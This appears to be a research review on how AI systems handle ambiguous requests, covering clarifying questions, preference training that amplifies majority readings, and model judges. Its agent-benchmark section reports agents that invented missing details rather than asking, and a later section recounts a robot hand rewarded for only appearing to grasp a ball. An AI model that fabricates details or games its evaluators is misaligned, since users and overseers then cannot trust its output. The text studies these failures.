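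When conventions conflict, a system can usually give every candidate answer because there are only a few, but this is often impossible when a detail is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding task that doesn't specify what value a program should fall back on when it can't parse its input, and nobody could list every possible value. The benchmark also includes requests that contradict themselves, such as one that asks for statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California. No reading satisfies that whole request, so a system has to ask or ignore part of it.

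### When to ask

A robot told to fetch the plant to the right of the sofa can respond in four ways. It can assume a frame of reference and fetch the plant, or do so while saying which side it means. It can also bring the plants from both sides, which satisfies the request under either reading, or ask which side is meant.

Let $p$ be the chance that the assumed reading is right, $C$ the cost of acting on the wrong one and $q$ the cost of asking. Acting on the assumption has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. If the answer to a question always settles the matter, the system should ask when

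$$(1-p)C > q.$$

We can measure both losses in seconds of the user's time, though the values below are made up. We can take a figure for $p$ from Liu and colleagues' captions. Among the true left–right captions that fitted only one frame, 88 percent fitted the viewer's. People giving instructions to a robot may choose frames differently.

| Task | $p$ | $C$ | $q$ | $(1-p)C$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
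| Write a caption | 0.88 | 5 s | 10 s | 0.6 s | write it |
| Fetch a plant, different plant in each frame | 0.88 | 120 s | 10 s | 14.4 s | ask |
| Fetch a plant, same plant in both frames | 0.88 | 0 s | 10 s | 0 s | fetch it |

For the caption, asking would never be worthwhile, because correcting a mistake takes less time than answering a question. For the robot, asking is worthwhile unless $p$ is above $1 - q/C \approx 0.92$. The last row is an agreeing item, so the robot doesn't need to identify which frame the user meant.

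Stating the assumption is often better than asking or staying silent. A caption that says "on the right as you look at the picture" takes a second longer to read but makes clear whose right is meant. A robot that states its choice before it sets off gives the user a chance to stop it, which lowers $C$. Answering under each reading works well when there are two short answers, but three independent two-way choices would require eight answers.

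The rule assumes that the user's answer settles the reading, but in one of Dobnik and colleagues' conversations, the answer to a question about whose perspective the speaker was using caused more confusion. If an answer settles the reading only with probability $a$, and the system otherwise uses its first guess, the system should ask when $a(1-p)C > q$. The robot should then ask only if $a$ is above about 0.69.

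The system also has to estimate $p$. If the robot wrongly estimates a 99 percent chance that it has the user's frame right, it calculates an expected loss of 1.2 seconds and sets off without asking. An overconfident system can therefore follow the rule exactly and almost never ask.

### People ask, and models describe one bus

In *RACQUET*, Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024) compared how people and models respond to such questions. They wrote 500 questions about photographs, such as "What color is the bus?" for a picture with several buses, and avoided pictures in which one bus stood out. They then sorted the answers by how they handled the ambiguity. "The bus is red" assumes that one particular bus is meant without signalling the assumption, while "The bus in the middle is blue" identifies the bus, so the listener can notice a misunderstanding. The most explicit answers describe several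 buses or ask which one the person means.

Four people answered 25 of the questions, and 91 percent of their answers were explicit. These included about as many questions as descriptions of several objects. GPT-4o, the most explicit model, gave explicit answers 43.3 percent of the time, and none of the models asked a question. LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat assumed one object without any hint in more than 79 percent of their answers, compared with 17.1 percent for Molmo 7B-D.

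Under the ask-or-assume rule, a model asked the colour of a bus needn't check which bus is meant, because a wrong answer does so little harm. But it should still say "The bus in the middle is red" rather than "The bus is red". The extra words take almost no effort, and without them the listener can't tell when the answer is about a different bus from the one they meant.

These models are now old, but the experiment also shows that mentioning an ambiguity while reasoning doesn't guarantee a suitable final answer. When Testoni and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, 69 percent of its responses mentioned several possible objects at some point. Yet none of the experiment's three models acknowledged the ambiguity in more than 16.1 percent of its final answers. When the models described a single object, it was the largest or most central one about 77 percent of the time, compared with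 45 to 52 percent for a random choice.

In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap inside four small language models. They asked the models whether sentences such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope" were ambiguous, and average accuracy on sentences of this kind was between 36 and 53 percent. A simple classifier that read the internal activations of two of the models got about 90 percent right. However, all 142 sentences in the classifier experiment were variants of the telescope sentence. The ambiguous ones typically named something to see with, such as binoculars, and the others named something like a book, so the classifier may only have learned to recognize viewing instruments.

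*CLARA* (2026) found similar results with vision-language models, which overestimated how well they understood vague commands and often produced something quite different from what the person wanted. In its user study, the outputs matched people's intentions better when the system first asked targeted questions.

### The plant to the right of the sofa

*AlloEgo-VLM*, which trains models to describe both viewpoints, also tested five models without that training. It asked them where things were without specifying a frame, and they named no frame in 94.6 to 100 percent of their answers. The percentages fit a set of 405 questions. If that was the number, GPT-4o named a frame in three answers, and two of those were correct.

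This measure probably exaggerates the ambiguity. GPT-4o judged the answers and was instructed to look for "from the perspective of" or similar wording. An answer such as "next to the sofa" doesn't need a frame of reference but would still count as ambiguous. The models, which include Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2, are also several generations old.

*AlloEgo-VLM* then used a simulated robot to test what happens when a system acts on such a request. When told to find the plant to the right of the sofa, the robot drives to the sofa and photographs the scene. Another program draws a red box around each plant, and the vision-language model describes where each boxed plant is. The robot then goes to the plant whose description best matches the request. To succeed, it has to choose the correct plant and stop within 1.5 metres of it.

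If a request did not specify a frame of reference and the object had a front, a response counted as a success only if it used the object's own frame. Other requests added "from your perspective", which made the robot's frame the correct one. The next table gives the proportion of successes in ten trials each for Qwen2.5-VL before and after *AlloEgo-VLM*'s training.

| Reference object | Unadapted, open request | Unadapted, robot's perspective | Trained, open request | Trained, robot's perspective |
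|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table (no front) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sofa facing the robot | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chair facing the robot | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Chair facing left | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Person facing the robot | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Wheelchair facing away | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The sofa results suggest that many of these "failures" came from a valid alternative reading. When the sofa faces the robot, the sofa's right is the robot's left. A model that interprets "right" from the robot's viewpoint will go to the wrong plant every time on the open request, and to the correct one when the request specifies the robot's perspective. The wheelchair results fit this explanation too, because a wheelchair facing away from the robot has its right on the same side as the robot's. A model guessing between two plants would fail ten times in a row only about once in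 a thousand times.

But *AlloEgo-VLM* reports only success rates, not which object the robot chose. A robot that went to a third plant, or stopped too far away, would also have failed. The 0.9 success rate for the robot's own perspective makes general trouble with seeing or driving unlikely, but only a record of the chosen plants could confirm the explanation. The results for the chair facing left don't fit the pattern, since the model did much better on the open request than when told to use its own perspective.

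In the trials with the person facing the robot, however, the unadapted model succeeded in two of ten on the open request and three of ten when told to use its own perspective. A preference for the viewer's frame can't explain these results, because the model usually failed even when told which frame to use. *AlloEgo-VLM* attributes the failures to strong backlighting and the difficulty of judging which way a person faces. Of these, only the lighting could explain the failures from the robot's own perspective, because that task doesn't require judging which way the person faces.

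Even if the robot's reading of "right of the sofa" was valid, going to that plant without asking may have been a poor decision. The trained model has the same problem. It found the plant on the sofa's own right in all ten trials, but if a user had meant the right side as seen by the robot, it would have chosen the wrong plant every time. Its perfect score shows that it learned the frame used for scoring and some ability to tell which way a sofa faces.

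The winning entry described in *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* answered questions under both readings. For a question about the space to the right of a chair, the system first answered from the camera's viewpoint, then estimated which way the chair faced, converted the direction and answered again. The final answer combined the two sets of points. This raised the success rate by 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points, from 68.8 to 70.5 percent with the best prompt. The system sometimes misjudged which way a chair faced, so the true effect of the frame could be larger, but this small gain is not evidence that the frame causes most of the remaining failures.

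### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Software tasks give a clearer measure of how much asking questions helps, because researchers can remove details, let a coding agent ask for them and test the finished program. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened 500 reports of software problems and gave the full versions to a simulated user. The agents almost never asked anything unless the prompt told them to. When it required them to ask, they solved up to 74 percent more problems than without questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89 percent as many problems as it did with the full reports.

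Knowing when to ask was harder, and only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were good at telling complete reports from incomplete ones, with accuracies of 89 and 84 percent. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews related studies, including a test in which ten language models asked too rarely, especially later in a conversation, and another in which agents made up missing details instead of asking.

Current models still depend heavily on asking questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client, then had to build the software without further help. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67 percent of the tasks. The table compares two other models from this test with two from Trinh and colleagues' test, in which each task has three to five gaps that the agent can ask about at any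 point.

| Test | Model | Couldn't ask | Could ask | Had all the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 39% | 91% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software | GPT-5.4 | near 0% | 1% | 67% |

Li and colleagues told the agents to ask about important missing details, so their results show how much asking helps, but not whether agents would choose to ask on their own. Some programs written without asking may have been reasonable readings of the request, but failed because the tests checked for details it didn't state.

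Trinh and colleagues let the agent decide whether to ask about a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks, and GPT-5.4 asked about 27 percent of those in the software tasks. The pass rates look worse because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that independently found 80 percent of the gaps would find all of them in a four-gap task 41 percent of the time ($0.8^4$).

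Many gaps also show up only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of a database task but no access to the database, the model found only 11 percent of the gaps. A request can look complete until the agent opens the database and finds, for instance, that nothing defines a "quick" pit stop in motor racing.

An agent can also misunderstand a requirement after the client has explained it. Li and colleagues gave each agent a separate quiz on what the client wanted. The agents gave plainly wrong answers on 2.8 to 6.4 percent of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained by the end of the conversation.

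### Too many questions

If a system asked about every open detail, people would soon stop using it. They routinely leave out details they expect a competent assistant to work out, and an assistant that hedges every sentence is tiring to read. The evidence supports this objection only to indiscriminate questions.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, assign explicit point values to the choice between asking and answering, an approach they trace to Paek and Horvitz (2000). In their shopping conversations, a model has to work out which item a customer means. It gains 1 point for the right item, loses 1 for a wrong one and loses 0.1 for each question. In the rule, $C$ is 2 and $q$ is 0.1, so a question that settles which item is meant is worth asking whenever the chance of error is above 5 percent.

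Without training or a description of the task, Qwen2.5-7B asked questions in 51.9 percent of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9 percent of the ambiguous ones. It scored 0.486 points per conversation, while a model that never asked scored 0.584. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart, so the low score is poor evidence against clarifying questions. After training on examples of when to ask, it asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the clear ones, and scored 0.938. This was fairly easy, because the model received a list of possible items, and in clear cases the list had only one. Khebour and Krishnaswamy mention that models may ask so little because training often scores a single reply and gives no credit for what the answer to a question makes possible.

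Questions can be wasteful even when they are relevant. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, Qwen 3 Coder asked users which files to change in about 19 percent of the tasks. It tended to search for the same files anyway, and it solved slightly fewer problems with this information than without it.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li et al., 2026) filters out questions whose answers wouldn't matter. The system proposes a question with two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. The question passes if, on at least one input, most of the programs for one answer agree on an output and most of the programs for the other agree on a different output. This is like asking "whose right?" only when the frames pick out different plants. Requiring agreement within each group makes it less likely that a bug in one program will be mistaken for a difference in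 meaning.

Fang and colleagues compared the questions asked with a list of those each task needed. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself, 59 percent of its questions were on the list, but it asked only 15 percent of the listed questions. An earlier method using GPT-5-mini asked 37 percent of the listed questions, but only 14 percent of its questions were on the list. The new system averaged 45 and 38 percent on these two measures across four models, so it missed most of the listed questions and asked many unlisted ones. Some of the unlisted questions may have been useful.

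Trinh and colleagues discourage excessive questions by combining both proportions into one score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

where precision is the share of questions that were relevant and recall the share of gaps they resolved. An agent that resolves four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, scores only 14.5 percent. But this formula weighs precision and recall equally whatever the task. The ask-or-assume rule would tolerate more unnecessary questions from a robot carrying something fragile than from a caption writer.

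*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies a more general version of the rule. The system lists several things the user might want, predicts how a user with each preference would answer a question, and estimates how much the answer would improve its response. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as a system that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions. When it also had examples of other users' preferences, it beat the system that always asked by about six percentage points.

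When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct wrong answers in a question-answering test, their system also asked fewer questions and reduced the total number of questions and corrections. The other methods asked more questions, although corrections had made asking less necessary. With reasoning effort set above low, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve.

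The users in these cooking and question-answering tests were simulated by language models, which don't get bored or annoyed. People who checked the simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer agreed with 72 of 89, so it was a reasonable judge of answers. But the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question themselves, and the results can't show how many questions a real person would put up with.

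## How preference training turns a minority reading into a wrong answer

Training may be one reason models assume a frame instead of asking about it. Once a model can produce fluent text, developers usually train it further on people's judgments of its answers, and each person judges by their own reading of the question. If most raters use the viewer's left and right, this training can almost eliminate answers that use the car's, even when a sizeable minority of raters prefer them.

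### From comparisons to a trained model

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing from the model they started with.

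Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Only the difference between the rewards matters. Suppose a picture shows a car facing the viewer with a ball on the viewer's right, and the question asks which side of the car the ball is on. If 70 percent of raters prefer "right" and 30 percent prefer "left", a reward difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$ reproduces this split.

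In the last step, training looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum, called the KL divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed. The best solution is $\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so training multiplies the odds of "right" over "left" by $e^{0.847/\beta} = (7/3)^{1/\beta}$. The next table assumes that the starting model gave both answers equal chances.

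| Penalty β | Odds of "right" multiplied by | "Right" after training | "Left" after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5.44 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that with no penalty, the best solution always gives the answer with the highest reward.

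The reward gap in this example reflects how many raters preferred "right", but the last step uses it as a measure of how much better "right" is. The same gap would appear if every rater used the viewer's frame and 30 percent clicked the wrong button, and 99.98 percent would then be an excellent result. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and compare it to a majority vote removing noise. In HH-RLHF, a dataset they use, raters disagree 37 percent of the time, and researchers think much of this disagreement is random.

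The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the 70/30 split and that training reaches the best solution. If developers first replace the raters' choices with the majority's, "right" wins every time in the reward model's training data, and no finite reward gap fits that data perfectly.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives that training barely shifts a behaviour if the starting model is already confident. How confident it has to be depends on β. If the starting model outputs "left" 99 percent of the time, training with β = 1 raises "right" only from 1 to 2.3 percent, but training with β = 0.1 raises it to 98 percent.

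### An answer that names both frames

The model could also say "on your right, which is the car's left". Suppose every rater prefers this to a short answer in the frame they don't use, and half also prefer it to a short answer in the frame they do use. Raters would then choose it over "right" in 65 percent of comparisons (all of the 30 percent who use the car's frame and half of the rest) and over "left" in 85 percent.

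If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward is about 0.69 higher for the fuller answer than for "right". At β = 0.1, the trained model would give the fuller answer about 95 percent of the time, even if the starting model gave it only 1 percent of the time and split the rest equally among the other answers. Strong training can therefore favour an answer that serves everyone, but only if the starting model sometimes produces it and raters don't mind the extra words.

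### Differences the reward model can't see

The reward model receives the question and the answer, but not the frame the rater had in mind. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such information hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as a rater's identity, the instructions they received, or a passing lapse of attention. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats each rater's rewards as unobserved, and most of the methods it covers use only the pooled comparisons.

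Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. This ranking can differ from the result of a direct vote. If only a quarter of raters prefer the fuller answer to the short answer in their own frame, "right" beats the fuller answer in 52.5 percent of comparisons. But the fuller answer does better against "left", so its average share of wins is 62.5 percent, compared with 61.25 percent for "right", and it gets the higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can benefit from answering dishonestly under this rule. Here, raters who want "right" to win could help it by falsely saying they prefer "left" to the fuller answer.

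Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose one unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20 percent gain ten. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 units, but the information loses 80 percent of the comparisons. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn against giving more weight to strong preferences, since catering to the most extreme users could be dangerous.

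To detect hidden context, they train a reward model to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible rewards.

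Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, in which raters chose the more helpful answer in one half of the data and the more harmless one in the other. The reward model's input didn't include the rater's instruction. In the bell-curve version, the visible text explained 89 percent of the variation in rewards for the helpfulness data alone and 77 percent for the harmlessness data alone, but 53 percent when they combined the two. The method detected that information was missing from its input but couldn't identify what was missing.

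A developer can use the distribution cautiously by scoring each answer on the low end of its predicted rewards instead of the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of the prompts. For the version with a list of rewards, the figure was 32 percent using the average and 13 percent using the low end. That version scored the more helpful answer higher for 66 percent of ordinary prompts, compared with 68 percent for the standard model. For the ball and the car, cautious scoring should give low scores to both "right" and "left", because each disappoints many raters, and favour the answer that names both frames.

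In the bell-curve version, comparisons alone don't determine the means and spreads. A 70/30 split fits means 0.52 apart with a combined spread of 1 just as well as means 5.2 apart with a combined spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse ratings of each answer's quality to determine them.

A single bell curve also has only one peak, so it can't represent the two groups of scores that two frames should produce. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a more flexible distribution and finds that its predictions more often have several peaks when people's ratings disagree more. The ratings themselves often form separate clusters, which could come from different readings or from differences in taste.

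### How reward models score disputed answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotation error caused fewer than a quarter of raters' disagreements. They examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with several raters for each pair of answers. Excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

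An underspecified prompt contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements in both. For example, one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described such a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. These disagreements resemble the one about the car's left and right, but they affect only about 5 to 8 percent of all pairs. Disputes about length were twice as common, at 38 and 44 percent of disagreements.

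Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models and checked whether the score gap was smaller when raters disagreed. One model, trained to predict combined ratings, gave an average gap of 1.57 on HelpSteer2 pairs with a clear favourite and 0.86 on pairs that most raters called a tie. On pairs where raters strongly disagreed about which response was better, the gap was 1.34, closer to the clear cases than to the ties.

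The table below shows how often several reward models picked the answer that raters preferred, and how well they detected strong disagreement. The detection score is the chance that a model ranks a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than a pair raters agreed on, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Reward model | MultiPref, preferred answer | MultiPref, detection | HelpSteer2, preferred answer | HelpSteer2, detection |
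|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 45.8% | 68.3% | 48.2% |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 43.8% | 67.8% | 48.9% |
| Bell curve, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method | 53.3% | 54.9% | 57.4% | 57.3% |
| Bell curve, Zhang and colleagues' method | 66.4% | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.2% |
| Distribution over five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 64.8% |

Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's didn't help the Bradley-Terry models detect disagreement. The earlier bell-curve method detected a little of it but became much worse at picking the preferred answer. Zhang and colleagues' version avoided that loss of accuracy by also using ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. Even the best detection score, 64.8 percent, would leave a developer with many false alarms.

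Choosing between two answers can also hide how many answers people would accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether three answers to each of 107 prompts were acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. They illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence, which has two possible answers. A procedure that keeps only one would discard either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

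For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three people, but about 80 percent would have met that condition if participants had accepted answers at random at their overall rate of 65 percent. The written reasons are better evidence. For example, all three people accepted a practical reply to a prompt about using Malay in a private company, and a single-winner procedure would keep that reply. Two of them also accepted another reply because it explained the tension between Malay's place in national identity and the way private companies communicate, but the procedure would discard it. Two acceptable answers need not be equally good, however, and Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model to see how it would score them.

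### From scores to answers

Researchers have measured how reward models score disputed answers, but there is less direct evidence that training then turns a small majority into near-certainty. Zhang and colleagues stopped at the reward models. Slocum and colleagues trained language models and found that standard preference training made a model more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Weakening the pull towards the majority reduced the overconfidence. This fits the formula, but each question had one correct answer and didn't involve different readings.

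*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) derives a similar effect for raters' temporary states. Independent slips tend to cancel out as more raters are added, but a tendency that many raters share remains and can grow during training. Researchers still have to measure the size of this effect in real systems, according to the paper. Muhumuza and colleagues, who studied disputed hate speech labels, likewise describe their extension to reward models as an untested hypothesis.

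Researchers dispute the more general claim that language models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues for it, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that answers to the same prompt will resemble one another anyway. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. An answer that a model rarely gives by default may therefore still be available on request.

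None of these studies trained a model on raters whose frames were known and then counted its answers. The ball and the car would suit such an experiment. Researchers could vary β and the proportion of raters who use each frame, then compare the results with the formula's predictions of 84.5 and 99.98 percent.

### What the rater believed

Raters can also misjudge what they are looking at. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but appeared to be holding it. The raters approved, and their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré propose crediting the feedback to the behaviour the rater believed had occurred, which here was grasping the ball.

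They represent a belief as a list of features and how strongly the rater thinks each is present. If $\epsilon_k(o)$ is the believed strength of feature $k$ in observation $o$, and $R_k$ is how much the rater values it, the feedback is

$$G(o) = \sum_k \epsilon_k(o)\,R_k.$$

We can apply this to the ball and the car with two features, "true in the viewer's frame" and "true in the car's frame", which the rater values at $R_v$ and $R_c$. When the car faces away, "right" can be true in both frames, so a rater's approval shows only that $R_v + R_c = 1$, and the rater could value either frame. If the car then faces the viewer, so that "right" is true only in the viewer's frame, and the rater gives "right" no credit, then $R_v = 0$ and so $R_c = 1$. Lang and Forré use "ambiguity" for the uncertainty that remains after all the feedback, and call a belief model "complete" if it removes that uncertainty.

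This calculation fails if the rater misjudges which way the car faces. Someone who cares only about the car's own side, but wrongly thinks the car faces away, will approve "right" in the second picture. The approval alone suggests that they use the viewer's frame. If we know which way they thought the car faced, we can attribute the approval to the car's frame.

We can usually invent a belief that makes a rater's choice look sensible, so we need separate evidence of what raters believe, which we could get, for instance, by asking them which way the car faces. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of large models to approximate human beliefs, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this.

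Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) show in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that beliefs can change preferences. In their experiment, some participants first watched a self-driving car drive well, and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. All participants then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

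The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video beforehand. The analysis used 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. These beliefs were also about what the car could do, not how to read a sentence. Still, two raters with the same values can choose different clips because they expect different things of the car, and a standard reward model would receive only their conflicting choices.

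### Whether to keep the minority reading

A developer may have good reasons to favour the majority reading. Most people may want it, since the viewer's frame was by far the more common one in Liu and colleagues' left–right captions. Users can also learn a fixed convention. A person who knows that an assistant always uses the viewer's left can translate its answers, which would be impossible if it switched frames at random.

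The next table compares how often four ways of answering give users an answer in the frame they meant, when 70 percent mean the viewer's frame and 30 percent mean the car's.

| Way of answering | Viewer's-frame users | Car's-frame users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the viewer's frame | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Viewer's frame 70% of the time, at random | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Each frame half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
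| Name both frames | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, can produce the second row. It splits the penalty into one part that keeps the model close to the starting model and another that rewards variety. With the right setting, the model's answers match the raters' proportions. This could suit a question about how to reduce income inequality, where a user may benefit from seeing several opinions. For the ball and the car, it satisfies fewer people than always using the majority's frame. As with a model trained to match soft labels, its answers across a series of questions may also not match any one person's.

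Another approach, max-min training, maximizes the reward of whichever group does worst. If the model can give only the two short answers and both groups care equally, this leads to the third row, however small the minority is. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) compares its method with max-min training and reports scores for the minority and majority separately. A single average would not show that the first row gives the smaller group nothing.

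Slocum and colleagues' method worked best at a setting between standard training and exact proportions, and quality fell when they increased variety further. Standard training did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, but on the hardest school-level problems, where the model had 128 attempts, the more varied model did 10 percent better because it tried different approaches.

Collecting several labels for every pair is expensive too. Kraus and Kroll advise developers to identify where costly ways of capturing preferences will help most. Zhang and colleagues suggest training a distributional reward model on a dataset with several raters per item and using it to flag disputed items in other data. Developers could then remove those items or handle them separately. For a question about left and right, they might reward an answer that states its frame of reference.

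The case for the majority reading applies only when the request doesn't specify a frame. If a user writes "from the driver's seat", nearly all raters should prefer the car's frame, and the same formula then favours that answer just as strongly. Training would do more serious harm if a habit learned on unspecified requests carried over to requests that specify a frame. Developers can check for this by comparing the model's scores on the same frame-specific questions before and after preference training.

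## How model judges and automatic checks reject valid answers

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers leave much of the grading to software. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's outputs. For numbers and programs, developers more often write an automatic check, which compares the answer with a stored one or runs tests on the program. Both can reject an answer that the question allowed. If their grades are used as rewards in training, the model learns to stop giving that answer.

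### Validating a judge against people

Before relying on a model judge, developers usually compare it with people. Several people rate the same outputs, and the developers reduce the ratings to one gold label per item and count how often the judge agrees with it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what this procedure does when a rater finds more than one rating reasonable. Most rating forms use forced choice, so the rater has to pick one option. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater ticks every option they find reasonable.

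Suppose a car faces the viewer with a ball on the viewer's right, and a model says the ball is to the left of the car. Raters have to say whether this answer is correct. In this made-up example, 10 percent of them think only of the driver's left and would accept only "yes". Another 30 percent think only of the viewer's left and would accept only "no". The other 60 percent notice both frames and think either answer could be right. We write these proportions as $\theta = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6)$.

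The first version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes how such proportions turn into recorded ratings:

$$O = F(E\theta).$$

$E$ gives the chance of rater error, where someone ticks a different response set from the one they would stand by after careful thought. $F$ gives the chance that a rater with a certain response set picks each option under forced choice. $O$ is the split the developers record.

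If nobody makes an error, $E$ changes nothing. Suppose the undecided raters say "no" three times out of four, because the viewer's frame comes to mind first. Then

$$O_{\text{yes}} = 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.25, \qquad O_{\text{no}} = 0.3 + 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.75.$$

The gold label is "no", and the model's answer counts as an error, although 70 percent of the raters would have accepted it.

We can't tell this from the recorded split. The split would be the same if 25 percent of raters accepted only "yes", 75 percent accepted only "no" and nobody was undecided. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even without rater error, forced choices determine $\theta$ only if the form has an option for every possible response set. Adding a third option, "could be either", would be enough here.

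In this example, rater error matters less than how undecided raters choose between "yes" and "no". If one rater in ten reports a wrong response set, with each of the two wrong sets equally likely, the share of "yes" answers rises only from 25 to 27.5 percent. If undecided raters instead say "yes" three times out of four, the share rises to 55 percent and the gold label reverses.

A model judge has its own tendencies when two options seem reasonable. The next table compares the raters with two hypothetical judges that each graded the answer many times.

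| Grader | Would accept "yes" | Would accept "no" | Says "yes" when forced | Says "no" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 70% | 90% | 25% | 75% |
| Judge A | 70% | 90% | 55% | 45% |
| Judge B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

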